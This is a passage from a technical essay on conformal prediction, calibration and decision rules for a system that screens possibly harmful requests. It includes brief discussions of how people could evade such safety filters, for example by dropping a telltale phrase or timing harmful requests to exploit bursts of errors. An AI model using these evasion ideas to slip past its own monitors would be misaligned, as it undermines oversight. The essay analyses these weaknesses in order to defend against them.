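Weighted conformal risk control guarantees only that the average risk is at most alpha, and the average risk stayed within that limit in all three experiments. The unweighted methods failed because they measured the risk on the wrong population, and more data from that population can make the failure worse. In another simulation, with a 40 percent cap on risk, the upper confidence bound failed in 5.7 percent of trials with 10 calibration cases and in every trial with 250. The small sample made the bound conservative, which happened to hide the shift.

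Lou and Luo's method can also fail without warning. When they gave the classifier in the clothing experiment less informative inputs, the estimated weights were too nearly equal and the failure rate rose from 6.5 to 28 percent. The effective sample size stayed at about 80 percent of the actual one, so it did not indicate a problem.

They also prove a bound on how much errors in the weights can add to the risk. The main term is the average error in the weights multiplied by half the range of the risk across features. If the weights are off by 0.2 on average and the risk ranges from 5 to 25 percent, this term adds 2 percentage points. If the risk is the same for every kind of request, wrong weights add nothing. A change in the probability of harm given the features adds a separate term, which nobody can estimate without labels from the new stream.

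Wu and colleagues report that their method and others keep valid coverage "under distribution shift" on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that are difficult for image classifiers. But they split the collection at random into training, calibration and test images, so the calibration and test images were exchangeable. The experiment therefore shows that the methods work on difficult images, but it doesn't test whether coverage holds when the test distribution differs from the calibration distribution.

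### When the system's actions change the requests

A system's own decisions can cause the shift. When 2 percent of requests were harmful, the system in the running example acted only on requests without a certain phrase. People with harmful aims may notice this and stop using the phrase. Of the requests without it, 2.0 percent would then be harmful, so the system should defer. If it kept the old likelihood, its credence that such a request is harmful would still be 1.2 percent, and it would act.

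A conformal threshold would fail in the same way. The share of all requests that lead to a harmful action rises from 1.2 to 2.0 percent, although the calibration data hasn't changed. Weighting the data by likelihood ratios doesn't correct this, because the probability of harm in a request without the phrase has changed. The operator can recalibrate on new requests, but people may then adapt to the new threshold. A Bayesian could model how they respond, but would depend on that model being right.

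### Adjusting the threshold after each outcome

Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a different approach in 2021, called adaptive conformal inference. It makes no assumption about how the cases arise and corrects the threshold after every outcome. The system keeps a working error rate a, which starts at alpha, and uses it to build each prediction set. After seeing the true outcome, it updates the rate:

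new a = a + γ × (alpha − error),

where the error is 1 if the set missed the truth and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. With an alpha of 5 percent and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers a by 0.0095 and a hit raises it by 0.0005. One miss therefore cancels out 19 hits.

The proof only requires adding up the updates. After T cases, a has changed by γ × (T × alpha − number of misses). Dividing by γT and rearranging gives

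share of misses = alpha + (first a − last a) / (γT).

When a is zero or below, the set contains every possible outcome and can't miss, so a never falls below −γ. The share of misses is therefore at most alpha + (alpha + γ)/(γT). With the numbers above, this limit is 5.6 percent after 1,000 cases, even if an adversary chooses every case after studying the system.

*Conformal Decision Theory* (2023) applies the same idea directly to decisions, without prediction sets. The method adjusts a control variable that sets how boldly the system acts, which in the running example could be the harm score below which it acts. After each decision, the variable changes by the step size times the tolerated loss minus the actual loss. A harmful action makes the system more cautious, and a run of decisions without harm makes it bolder.

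This bounds the average loss only if there is a setting cautious enough that staying at or below it for some fixed number of steps keeps the average loss over those steps low (*Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors*, 2024). A system handling requests can easily meet this condition because it can stop acting. A moving robot may need several steps to stop, and stopping might not prevent a collision.

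Controlling decisions also requires less feedback than adaptive conformal inference, which needs the true label of every request, including those the system refused. To control harmful actions, the operator needs to know only which actions did harm. But if harm is discovered months later, the system can keep acting at too permissive a setting until then.

### What a long-run average leaves unprotected

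A bound on the average error rate allows errors to come in bursts. Suppose the system above gets its first 1,000 cases right. Its working error rate then climbs from 5 to 55 percent, and up to 58 of the next sets in a row can miss before the rate reaches zero, yet the overall share of misses would still be 5.5 percent. An attacker could send harmless requests until the working error rate was high and then send the harmful ones.

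Like marginal coverage, the average allows all the errors to affect one group of people. Safe decisions after a harmful action also bring the average back down, but they don't undo an irreversible loss. For losses like that, the operator needs a limit on how bold the system can become, whatever its record.

### Which failure is easier to detect?

A wrong model is often easier to detect, because it can show up in data the operator already has. Fong and Holmes suggest comparing the Bayesian interval with the conformal one computed from the same posterior. In their diabetes experiment, the bad prior gave Bayesian intervals with an average length of 1.14 and conformal intervals with an average length of 1.87, a difference that clearly signalled a problem before anyone used the predictions.

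The check has to cover the part of the distribution that matters for the decision. In the heavy-tailed example, the 90 percent intervals cover 93.5 percent of errors, so they would look slightly too wide in a routine coverage check. The problem appears only in the rare large errors, where the normal model predicts that one error in 1,000 will fall beyond the 0.1 percent limit, but about six would.

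Checking the calibration data can't rule out a failure of exchangeability, because the failure concerns cases that haven't arrived yet. An operator without labels can still spot a change in the mix of requests by testing whether a classifier can tell old requests from new ones. But Lou and Luo point out that if the same kinds of request become more harmful, every statistic computed from unlabelled requests can look normal while the guarantee fails.

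With labels, the operator can count errors, but this takes time. Suppose the operator raises an alarm at ten or more errors in 100 labelled requests. If the error rate doubled from 5 to 10 percent, the operator would detect the change 55 percent of the time. If the rate stayed at 5 percent, the operator would raise a false alarm 3 percent of the time.

Most Bayesian models also assume that new cases resemble old ones, so a Bayesian operator has to watch for both failures. The labels should come from a random sample of all requests, including those the system would have carried out or refused. With the utilities in the table, sending 1 percent of requests to a reviewer lowers average utility per request by at most 0.003 units, but it takes 10,000 requests to collect 100 labels.

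## Which decision makers need a prediction set, and which need a probability?

An agent needs a probability if it wants the highest average utility, but a prediction set chosen with the agent's decision in mind is enough if the agent wants to be nearly certain of reaching some minimum utility. Each of these claims follows from a theorem.

### What a calibrated forecast is good for

The best response to a forecast is the action that would have the highest expected utility if the forecast were right. Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives each request a probability of harm. Among the requests with a forecast of 4 percent, 4 percent are harmful, so acting on all of them gives an average utility of 1 − 20 × 0.04 = 0.2, and deferring all of them gives 0.66. The agent would calculate the same averages from the forecast. This holds for every action at every forecast, so the best response does at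 least as well on average as any other policy that uses only the forecast.

This argument needs no prior and works for any utility table. If the loss from using a reviewer's time fell from 0.3 to 0.1, an agent with a calibrated forecast could lower its threshold for acting from 1.6 to 0.5 percent. An agent with only prediction sets tuned to the old table couldn't tell which requests to treat differently. Savage and Wald gave reasons to maximise expected utility under some probabilities, and calibration makes that policy perform well at the frequencies that actually occur.

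However, even the best policy based on a forecast is limited by the quality of that forecast. Guo, Li and Mu (2026) note in *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* that calibrated forecasts need not be fully informative. If every forecast is the overall rate of 2 percent, the best response is to defer every time, for an average of 0.68. Forecasts that use the telltale phrase raise the average to 0.744.

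### Decision calibration

Full calibration is hard to achieve with many labels. With two labels, the forecast is a single number, so an operator can compare each range of values with the record. With ten labels, there are 92,378 possible forecasts even if the forecaster rounds every probability to the nearest 10 percent, and most would not recur often enough to check. Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, say that guaranteeing full calibration is tractable only for very low-dimensional problems.

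Decision calibration is a weaker requirement. It groups cases by which action is the best response to the forecast, and requires the average forecast in each group to match the label frequencies in that group. The agent then correctly estimates, for each group, its average utility and the average utility any other single action would have given. So it can't raise its average utility by swapping one action for another throughout a group.

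A system might still gain by treating part of a group differently. Suppose half the requests it acts on have a forecast of 0.5 percent and half have 1.5 percent, while the true rates are 0 and 2 percent. The forecasts and the true rates both average 1 percent, so the forecasts pass the test, but the system would do better to defer the second half. However, the true rates could equally well be 2 and 0 percent, and then deferring the second half would be a mistake.

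*Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* considers an agent in this position, which knows only that its forecasts pass certain tests. The agent picks the policy with the highest average utility in the worst case those tests allow. Suppose the forecast is 1 percent for half of requests and 3 percent for the other half, and the agent knows only that the overall rate of harm is 2 percent, as forecast. All the harm could be in the half with the lower forecast, at a rate of 4 percent. The best response to the forecasts acts on that half and defers the rest, so it would then average only 0.45. Deferring everything averages 0.68 wherever the harm is, and no policy has a better worst case.

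If the forecasts also pass the decision-calibration tests, the half that the agent acts on must have a 1 percent rate of harm. The best response is then guaranteed to average 0.735, and it becomes the robust policy. The paper proves that this holds in general. A problem with m actions has m such tests, and once a forecast passes them all, the robust policy is the best response. When the forecaster was not trained for a particular decision, the agent can still compute a robust policy from weaker properties, such as calibration within bins. These results assume a risk-neutral agent with a finite number of actions.

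### Aiming for a guaranteed minimum

*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) instead considers an agent who judges an action by its value at risk, the highest utility that the action reaches with probability at least 1 − alpha.

At an alpha of 5 percent, acting on a request has a value at risk of 1 if the chance of harm is at most 5 percent, and −19 if it is higher. Given the values at risk of the other actions, the agent should act when the chance of harm is at most 5 percent, abstain when it is at least 95 percent, and defer in between. At this alpha, the agent that Kiyani and colleagues call risk-averse is less cautious than an expected-utility maximiser, which stops acting at a 1.6 percent chance of harm.

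This version of the aim requires the true probabilities for each request, so Kiyani and colleagues relax it as conformal prediction relaxes conditional coverage. For each case, the system picks an action and a certificate, which is a predicted minimum for the action's utility. Over all cases, the actual utility must meet or exceed the certificate with probability at least 1 − alpha. Subject to that, the system should make the average certificate as high as possible.

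### The max-min rule

Suppose the agent sees only a prediction set and knows that such sets have marginal coverage of at least 1 − alpha. Kiyani and colleagues show that it should use the max-min rule, which picks the action whose worst utility over the set is highest. In the running example, the rule works like this:

| Prediction set | Worst case if acting | Worst case if deferring | Worst case if abstaining | Choice |
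|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 1 | 0.7 | −0.5 | Act |
| Both labels | −19 | −0.3 | −0.5 | Defer |
| Harmful | −19 | −0.3 | 0 | Abstain |

The certificate is the chosen action's lowest utility across the outcomes in the prediction set. The actual utility is at least that high whenever the set contains the true outcome, so the certificate holds with probability at least 1 − alpha.

Kiyani and colleagues show that no policy has a better worst case than the max-min rule. They take any policy and any non-empty set, and imagine a world in which every case gets that set and the true label is always the one in the set that is worst for the policy's action. Coverage in this world is 100 percent, so the agent can't rule it out, and the policy's guaranteed utility can't exceed its worst utility over the set. The max-min rule chooses the action for which that worst utility is highest.

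This is a weak kind of optimality. In the running example, the worst such world for the max-min rule is one where every request is harmful and gets both labels, and the rule earns −0.3 each time. A system that always defers without looking at the sets also never earns less than −0.3, so its worst case is the same. The better argument for the max-min rule is that it chooses the highest certificate for each set separately, so it can certify 1 instead of 0.7 when the set contains only "harmless".

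### Why sets lose nothing for this agent

Kiyani and colleagues prove that a value-at-risk agent can do as well with prediction sets as with the full distribution over labels, even though a set contains less information. With well-designed sets, the max-min rule can reach the highest average certificate that any policy can reach with full knowledge of the distribution.

The proof starts with the best policy and its certificates. For each case, the prediction set is the set of labels for which the chosen action earns at least the certificate. This set contains the true label exactly when the certificate holds, so it has the required coverage. The chosen action earns at least the certificate for every label in the set, so the max-min rule certifies at least as much. Conversely, the max-min rule turns any valid sets into a policy and certificates, as in the table.

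If a prediction set comes out empty, the proof's construction adds the label that allows the highest utility, since this can't lower coverage. In the running example that label is "harmless", so the system would act on a request after ruling out every label, when an operator would probably prefer it to defer.

The construction also starts with the best decision and derives the set from it. Sets are therefore enough to convey the decision, but finding the best sets still requires the probability of each label given the features.

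### Where the best sets spend their errors

An alpha of 5 percent allows errors on up to 5 percent of requests, and the best sets allow those errors wherever doing so raises the certificates most. In the stream from the discussion of alpha above, 40 percent of requests have a 1 percent chance of harm and the rest have a 30 percent chance. Giving the set "harmless" to all of the safer group causes errors on only 0.4 percent of the stream. The remaining 4.6 percentage points are enough to give the same set to some of the riskier requests, about 15 percent of the whole stream. Each of these riskier requests then has a certificate of 1 instead of −0.3.

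The average certificate rises from 0.22 to 0.42. But acting on a riskier request yields 5.4 fewer units of utility on average than deferring it, so average utility falls from 0.56 to −0.27. Although the policy is optimal for value at risk, an operator who believed the utility table would find it unacceptable. With an alpha of 0.4 percent, the best sets would lead the system to act only on the safer group.

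### Risk Averse Calibration

Kiyani and colleagues turn the theory into an algorithm called Risk Averse Calibration. It relies on a result that a single number β, the weight given to coverage, determines how the best prediction sets distribute errors.

1. A model supplies an estimated probability for each label.
2. For a given β, the system finds the set for each case that maximises the certificate plus β times the estimated coverage.
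3. For a new case, the system takes each candidate label in turn, treats it as the true one, and adds the case to the calibration data. It finds the smallest β at which the sets contain the true label in at least 1 − alpha of the n + 1 cases.
4. It keeps the candidate if the new case's set at that β contains it.
5. It applies the max-min rule to the labels it has kept.

In the running example, giving a request the set "harmless" instead of both labels raises the certificate by 1.3 and lowers coverage by the chance of harm, p. This is worthwhile if βp is at most 1.3. With β = 26, the system would act when its estimate of p is at most 5 percent, abstain when it is at least 98.8 percent, and defer in between.

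If the data are exchangeable, these sets have their stated coverage even when the model's probabilities are poor, but the certificates will then be lower than they could be.

### X-rays and film recommendations

Kiyani and colleagues tested the method on a database of chest X-rays with four labels, using 10 percent of the images for calibration and 20 percent for testing. The system had to choose among four actions, with these utilities:

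| Action | Patient is normal | Has pneumonia | Has COVID-19 | Has lung opacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Antibiotics | 2 | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| Quarantine | 2 | 3 | 10 | 4 |
| Additional testing | 4 | 7 | 8 | 10 |

One experiment compared Risk Averse Calibration with the best response to a decision-calibrated model and with the max-min rule applied to three other kinds of conformal set. The best response had the highest average utility, as the theory of calibration predicts, but it took no action in over 60 percent of COVID-19 cases. At an alpha of 2 percent, Risk Averse Calibration took no action in fewer than 10 percent of these cases, and its average utility was less than 5 percent below that of the best response. It also had higher certificates and higher average utility than the other set-based methods.

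The second test used MovieLens, a collection of film ratings from 1 to 5. Recommending a film had a utility equal to its rating minus 3, and not recommending it had a utility of 0. The best response again had the highest average utility, but it often recommended films that the user had rated 1 or 2. At an alpha of 5 percent, Risk Averse Calibration cut these bad recommendations by 75 percent and lowered average utility by 15 percent.

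### Did the sets help, or were the utilities wrong?

A system that ignores most COVID-19 cases may have been correctly following the utility table it was given. Suppose a patient either has COVID-19, with probability q, or is normal. Taking no action has an expected utility of 10 − 10q, and additional testing has 4 + 4q, so no action is the better choice until q reaches about 43 percent, though few doctors would send a patient home untested at that probability.

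In the table, missing a case of COVID-19 scores 0, only slightly worse than the 2 for quarantining a healthy person. Kiyani and colleagues say they produced the table with ChatGPT as a proof of concept, though the accompanying text, also generated, describes ignoring an infection as "extremely harmful". If a miss scored −90 instead of 0, the best response would be to order a test whenever q was above 5.8 percent. The max-min rule has a similar effect with the original table. An agent that applied value at risk to each patient separately, at an alpha of 2 percent, would take no action only when q was at most 2 percent. An expected-utility maximiser would use the same threshold if a miss scored −286.

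The experiment therefore compares two attitudes to missed cases as well as two ways of expressing uncertainty. To separate them, one could lower the score for a miss until the best response missed as few cases as Risk Averse Calibration, then compare average utility on the original table. If the forecasts are fully calibrated, the best response can't lose this comparison to any policy based on the same forecasts. A policy with a higher average on the original table and no more misses would also have a higher average on the new table, where the best response is already optimal. (Decision calibration is tied to one table, so the forecaster would need recalibrating for the new one.)

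The outcome is less certain with real forecasts. Risk Averse Calibration has the advantage that its guarantee doesn't depend on the model's probabilities, but the guarantee is marginal, so it could hold even if the system missed every case of a rare disease.

In the film example, a film with a 70 percent chance of a rating of 4 and a 30 percent chance of a 2 has an expected utility of 0.4, so recommending it is the better choice given the utilities in the table. A company that worries about losing users over bad recommendations should assign those recommendations a utility below −1.

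### Objections to value at risk

Value at risk, a standard measure in finance, is often criticized because it does not account for the size of losses beyond the quantile, and the same objection applies here. At an alpha of 5 percent, the agent acts on a request with a 4 percent chance of harm whether a harmful action scores −19 or −19,000. This is a serious defect for systems that might do rare but enormous damage.

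The other objection is that value at risk is not subadditive, meaning that two risks together can look worse than the sum of the two taken separately. Suppose two independent requests each have a 4 percent chance of harm. Acting on either one has a value at risk of 1. But the chance that at least one is harmful is 7.8 percent, so acting on both has a value at risk of −18, not 2. The agent would act on each request if they came one at a time. If they came as a pair, it would act on one and defer the other, although the two are identical, because that policy earns at least 0.7 with probability 96 percent. Expected utilities simply add up, so an expected-utility maximiser makes the same choices however the operator groups the requests. (A value-at-risk agent also violates Savage's sure-thing principle.)

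One remedy is conditional value at risk, which is the average utility over the worst alpha of outcomes. For the request with a 4 percent chance of harm, this is −15 for acting and −0.1 for deferring, so the agent defers. The measure accounts for the size of the loss and is subadditive. It is also very cautious. At an alpha of 5 percent, the agent would act only if the chance of harm was below 0.08 percent. Prediction sets are of little use to such an agent. If it knew only that the label "harmless" had at least a 95 percent chance of being right, it would never act, because it would have to allow for harm in all of the worst 5 percent of outcomes.

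The max-min rule ignores the size of the tail, but this also makes it easier to apply. The rule depends only on how the possible results rank, so an operator can use it on a prediction set without putting a number on the worst ones. In the running example, deferring when the set contains both labels requires only the judgement that a harmful action is the worst result, and that wasting a reviewer's time on a harmful request is better than refusing a harmless one. This could help when people agree that an outcome is terrible but not on how terrible. The operator still has to judge how terrible it is when choosing alpha, which sets how often the outcome may happen.

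If the day's total is what matters, an operator can also answer the objection about pairs by treating a whole day's requests as one case. Each calibration case would then have to be a whole day, so there would be far fewer of them.

### A guarantee for each action

In the stream with a safer and a riskier group, the best sets at an alpha of 5 percent led the system to act on about 55 percent of requests, and 9 percent of those actions were harmful, nearly twice alpha. Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, close this gap by requiring that, for each action, the certificates hold with probability at least 1 − alpha among the cases in which the system takes that action. For the action of carrying out a request, this requirement caps selective risk.

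In that stream, the riskier requests the system could act on would then fall from 15 percent to 6.4 percent of the total. Average utility would rise from −0.27 to 0.21. That is still well below the 0.56 from deferring all the riskier requests, because an alpha of 5 percent is too high for these utilities.

The new requirement is harder to meet than coverage for groups named in advance, because the prediction sets determine which action the system takes. Changing the sets therefore also changes which cases count towards each action's guarantee. For this reason, the equivalence between policies and sets holds in only one direction. The best sets always yield a policy that meets the requirement, but a policy not derived from sets might do better. Zhu and colleagues extend the method of Gibbs, Cherian and Candès for overlapping groups. Their algorithm fits one threshold per action to the calibration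 cases and the new case together.

On the chest X-rays, at an alpha of 5 percent, the new method made critical errors in 0.35 percent of cases, compared with 3.99 percent for Risk Averse Calibration. It did so mainly by ordering more tests:

| Method | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | Additional testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-conditional method | 4.87% | 1.11% | 2.72% | 91.31% |
| Risk Averse Calibration | 30.94% | 0.68% | 0% | 68.38% |
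| Best response | 44.45% | 1.82% | 0% | 53.73% |

Zhu and colleagues argue that the stronger guarantee doesn't come from excessive caution, because the average set grew only from 3.25 to 3.37 labels. But there are only four labels, so both methods ruled out less than one per patient on average. A clinic that tested everyone would never score below 4 on the utility table and would make no critical errors. Compared with that policy, the method adds a different choice for 9 percent of patients, including the quarantine cases that the other methods never identified.

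In another test, focused on one rare action, coverage among the cases that received it was about 93 percent, slightly short of the 95 percent target but clearly better than the 87 percent for Risk Averse Calibration. The theorem assumes that the thresholds minimise a loss exactly, but the software approaches the minimum in steps, which may explain some of the shortfall.

### Conformal methods that produce probabilities

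Conformal prediction can also serve agents that maximise expected utility. A conformal predictive distribution is a full probability distribution for a numerical outcome, derived from the same rank argument as a prediction set. With Czuber's 19 counts, the next count is equally likely to take any of 20 positions in the ranking relative to them. Ignoring ties, the distribution therefore puts 5 percent probability below the smallest count, 5 percent between each neighbouring pair and 5 percent above the largest.

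*Conformal predictive decision making* (Vovk and Bendtsen, 2018) uses these distributions to choose actions. The distributions exist only for numerical outcomes, so the system predicts the utility of carrying out a request rather than whether the request is harmful. It can do this for each possible action and take the one with the highest expected utility. Vovk and Bendtsen prove that a system of this general type is asymptotically efficient, meaning that its decisions approach the best possible as the data grow.

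With limited data, these probabilities are right only on average over all cases, but the argument for the best response requires them to be right among cases with the same forecast. *Reliable Decisions with Threshold Calibration* identifies one such problem. When a decision depends on whether a number will exceed a cutoff, forecasts that are calibrated on average can still give the wrong expected loss. For example, outcomes might exceed the forecast's 95th percentile 5 percent of the time overall, but 9 percent of the time when the forecast is close to a safety limit and 1 percent otherwise. A system that relied on the 5 percent figure near the limit would do harm almost twice as often as forecast.

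*Conformal Predictive Decision Making* (Lanngren, Toremark and Hallberg Szabadváry, 2025) compares conformal decisions with Bayesian decisions and with decisions based on a single predicted value. When the systems learned online, updating after every case, the conformal system generally did worse than the other two, though it showed signs of being more robust to noisy data and lopsided utilities. When the systems trained once and calibrated on separate data, the conformal system consistently did better than both.

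The comparison doesn't settle which source of probabilities is better. All the data were synthetic. In the master's thesis behind the paper, Lanngren and Toremark (2025) explain that they considered only decisions with two options and, to keep the two approaches distinct, gave them different models. The conformal systems used ridge regression, kernel ridge regression or nearest neighbours, while the Bayesian ones used Bayesian ridge regression or Gaussian processes. A better fit to the data could therefore account for either result. A fairer test would compare decisions based on a Bayesian model's posterior with those based on a conformal distribution built from the same model.

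## Is conformal prediction a kind of Bayesian inference?

Conformal prediction is not Bayesian inference in the usual sense, because no ordinary prior leads to the probabilities behind it. But its formulas look like the result of a Bayesian calculation, and Snell and Griffiths argue that they are a special case of one.

### The average loss as an area

The argument borrows from Bayesian quadrature, which estimates the area under a curve from a few known points by putting a prior on the curve. Here, the curve describes the losses for one fixed setting of the system, with all possible future cases lined up from 0 to 1 in order of loss, smallest first. The height of the curve at each point is the loss there, so the area under it is the average loss.

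The n calibration losses are heights of this curve at n unknown positions, which divide the line into n + 1 gaps. Within each gap, the curve can't rise above the calibration loss at the right-hand end. In the last gap, it can't rise above B, the largest possible loss. The average loss is therefore at most the sum of each gap's width times the upper limit on the curve's height there. This holds for every possible curve, so the bound doesn't depend on the prior on curves.

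Nobody knows the widths. But if the losses are independent draws from a continuous distribution, their positions are independent uniform draws between 0 and 1, so the widths are equally likely to be any n + 1 non-negative numbers that add up to 1. This is called the Dirichlet(1, ..., 1) distribution. Snell and Griffiths draw random widths U from it, multiply them by the sorted losses ℓ, and call the total L⁺:

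L⁺ = U₁ℓ₍₁₎ + ... + Uₙℓ₍ₙ₎ + Uₙ₊₁B.

Each width has mean 1/(n + 1), so the mean of L⁺ is (ℓ₁ + ... + ℓₙ + B)/(n + 1). Conformal risk control keeps this same quantity at or below alpha, so split conformal prediction follows as a special case.

Suppose three calibration cases have losses of 0, 0.2 and 0.4, and the largest possible loss is 1. The mean of L⁺ is 1.6/4, or 0.4, so conformal risk control would accept this setting at an alpha of 40 percent. But L⁺ varies a lot around its mean. It is 0.24 if the widths are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and 0.62 if they are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5. For x between 0.4 and 1, the probability that L⁺ exceeds x is (1 − x)³/0.48. L⁺ therefore has a 45 percent chance of exceeding 0.4, and the operator would have to raise alpha to about 71 percent to be 95 percent sure that L⁺ stays within it.

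Snell and Griffiths propose using this whole distribution instead of its mean. Their rule picks the least cautious setting at which L⁺ is at most alpha with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent.

For losses of 0 or 1, this rule is equivalent to the exact binomial bound of Bates and colleagues, described earlier. With k errors in n cases, L⁺ is the total width of k + 1 gaps, which follows a Beta(k + 1, n − k) distribution. The chance that L⁺ is at most alpha equals the chance of seeing more than k errors in n cases when the true risk is alpha. With 199 calibration cases, a 5 percent cap and a required probability of 90 percent, both rules therefore allow five errors.

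That Beta distribution is also the posterior of a Bayesian agent who starts as though it had already seen one error and no successes. The posterior mean is (k + 1)/(n + 1). The agent's prior, Beta(1, 0), is not a proper probability distribution, because its total weight, concentrated near a risk of 100 percent, is infinite.

### The experiments

Snell and Griffiths compared the methods over 10,000 random data sets, aiming for the true risk to exceed alpha in at most 5 percent of them. In a simulation with 10 calibration cases and an alpha of 40 percent, the risk exceeded alpha in 20.92 percent of trials under conformal risk control and in 0.11 percent under the Dirichlet rule. The second experiment used MS-COCO, a collection of photographs that can each show several kinds of object. Each trial had 1,000 calibration images, and the loss was the share of objects in an image that the prediction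 set left out.

| Method | Trials above the target risk | Average set size |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | 43.76% | 2.93 |
| Dirichlet rule at 95% | 5.11% | 3.04 |
| Bates and colleagues, with Hoeffding's bound | 0% | 3.57 |

Conformal risk control guarantees only that the average risk stays within the 40 percent cap. The average in the simulation was 33.6 percent, so its figures do not show a failure.

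It is fairer to compare the Dirichlet rule with Bates and colleagues' method, which gives the same kind of guarantee. Snell and Griffiths ran that method only on the photographs and only with Hoeffding's bound, which ignores how much the losses vary. With 1,000 cases and a delta of 5 percent, the bound adds 3.9 percentage points to the observed risk. If the losses had a standard deviation of 0.2, the usual large-sample margin would be about 1 point. The Dirichlet rule beat this crude bound, but that doesn't show that being Bayesian gave it an advantage.

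In the simulation, the risk also exceeded the 40 percent cap in only 0.11 percent of trials, far below the 5 percent allowed. It averaged 17.6 percent, so the rule left more than half of the permitted risk unused. The rule was this cautious because it assumes nothing about the losses except their maximum. But each loss was the average of four independent pass-or-fail checks. An operator who knew this could treat the 10 cases as 40 checks and use the exact binomial bound. The risk would then average 27 percent and exceed the cap in only 3.5 percent of trials.

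### Does the bound hold for every prior?

Snell and Griffiths present L⁺ as a bound on the posterior risk for any prior consistent with the calibration data, but it fails for some of these priors. Suppose a system makes no errors in 19 calibration cases. The bound implies that the probability that its true risk is at most 10 percent is at least 1 − 0.9¹⁹, or 86 percent. But suppose an agent's prior credence was 95 percent that the risk was 15 percent, and 5 percent that it was 5 percent. Both hypotheses are consistent with 19 successes, yet after updating, the agent's credence that the risk is at most 10 percent is only 30 percent.

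The bound fails here because the Dirichlet distribution describes the gaps before anyone has seen the losses. Once the losses are known, a prior can provide information about where the gaps are. If the true risk is 15 percent and none of the 19 cases was an error, the last gap must be at least 0.15 wide, but the Dirichlet distribution gives it an average width of 0.05.

The rule still has a frequentist guarantee when losses are 0 or 1, because it then matches the exact binomial bound. The derivation doesn't establish a guarantee for losses in between, although the failure rates in both experiments were close to or below the target.

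### From Fisher to Hill

R. A. Fisher reasoned the same way in his fiducial argument of 1930. Suppose a scale's error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 gram, whatever the object's true weight. Before weighing, the reading has a 95 percent chance of being within 1.96 grams of the true weight. Fisher held, without using a prior, that after a reading of 10 grams the true weight has a 95 percent probability of being between 8.04 and 11.96 grams. Someone who knew that most such objects weigh 13 grams would assign that range a different probability.

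Datta and colleagues argue that conformal prediction belongs to this tradition. They make the connection through a rule that Harold Jeffreys proposed for three observations. Given the first two, the third is equally likely to fall below both, between them or above both. Fisher objected that this was meaningful only as a statement about frequencies in repeated samples. In 1968, Bruce Hill extended the rule to any number of observations and called it A(n). Given n observations, the next has a probability of 1/(n + 1) of falling in each of the gaps they define.

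Conformal prediction relies on the same equal chances for the ranks, but only before anyone has seen the data. Hill's rule and the Dirichlet step both keep those chances after the data are known. In the Dirichlet step, each gap has an average width of 1/(n + 1), so the next loss is equally likely to fall in any of them.

### Why no ordinary prior gives Hill's rule

Hill proved that no ordinary probability distribution satisfies his rule for any n if ties are excluded. The case of two exchangeable observations shows why. The rule requires the second to be equally likely to fall above or below the first, whatever the first is. For any number M, let p be the probability that the first observation is above M.

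1. With probability p/2, the first observation is above M and the second is higher still.
2. By symmetry, with probability p/2 the second observation is above M and the first is higher still.
3. Both observations are above M in either case, so the probability that both are above M is at least p. It can't be more than p, because p is the probability that the first one is.
4. The probability that M separates the two, with the first above it and the second not, is therefore zero.

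This is true of every M. If the first observation is larger than the second, some fraction lies between them, and all the fractions can be numbered in a single list. In ordinary probability theory, if every event in a numbered list has zero probability, the probability that at least one of them happens is also zero. The first observation would then have no chance of being the larger, but the rule gives it a chance of one half.

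The last step uses countable additivity, which requires probabilities to add up over an infinite list. In *Diffuse Models for Sampling and Predictive Inference*, Lane and Sudderth (1978) show that distributions satisfying Hill's rule do exist if probabilities have to add up only over finite lists. De Finetti thought this weaker requirement was enough.

### How the weaker requirement leads to a sure loss

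Probabilities of this weaker kind can be nonconglomerable, which means that an agent's current probability for an event lies outside the range of probabilities it would have after learning the answer to some question. Datta and colleagues cite a proof that anyone who follows Hill's rule at every sample size has nonconglomerable probabilities.

The two observations are enough to build an example. Suppose a referee sees both. If the first is larger, the referee announces the position on the list of the earliest fraction that lies between them. Otherwise, the referee tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and announces the number of tosses. For any particular number, an agent that follows Hill's rule gives zero probability to the referee getting it from the list and a positive probability to the referee getting it from the coin. So whatever number it hears, the agent becomes certain that the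 first observation was not the larger, although it gave that a probability of one half before the announcement.

An opponent can exploit this by selling the agent, for 0.5, a ticket that pays 1 if the first observation is larger, waiting for the announcement, and then buying the ticket back for nothing. The agent loses 0.5 every time, so this is a Dutch book.

Not everyone counts this against the rule. Hill (1989), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Prediction and Statistical Inference*, discusses it within de Finetti's theory of subjective probability. Coolen (2005), in *On Nonparametric Predictive Inference and Objective Bayesianism*, quotes Hill as calling it "simple, coherent, and plausible". Its coherence depends on which bets the agent has to offer. Lane and Sudderth (1985), in *Coherent Predictions are Strategic*, consider a bookmaker who posts odds on data and an outcome jointly, and on the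 outcome given the data. The bookmaker can avoid a sure loss exactly when the probabilities are finitely additive and the overall odds are the average of the conditional odds. The agent above fails this test for the referee's announcement, because its later odds are always zero and can't average to one half. It may still pass for bets on the next observation given the earlier ones.

### Does a betting argument matter to a method that offers no bets?

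The Dutch book argument doesn't apply to the coverage guarantee, because the guarantee doesn't set betting odds once the data are known. A Bayesian whose model treats the cases as exchangeable must also accept the guarantee before seeing the data. Datta and colleagues accept this, but they object to people who turn a conformal output into probabilities and then update or reuse them as beliefs.

The conformal predictive distributions that Vovk and Bendtsen use to choose actions are open to the objection, since choosing by expected utility amounts to accepting bets at those probabilities. A system is also betting if it carries out a request because the prediction set contains only "harmless" and treats the 95 percent coverage level as its chance of being right.

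Even so, the Dutch book is a remote danger. It requires infinitely many possible announcements, but real measurements have limited range and precision, so they can take only finitely many values. (Ties are then possible, so Hill's rule can't hold exactly either.) A more realistic threat is a better-informed opponent, such as someone with harmful aims who learns to avoid the telltale phrase.

### Dependence on which cases come up

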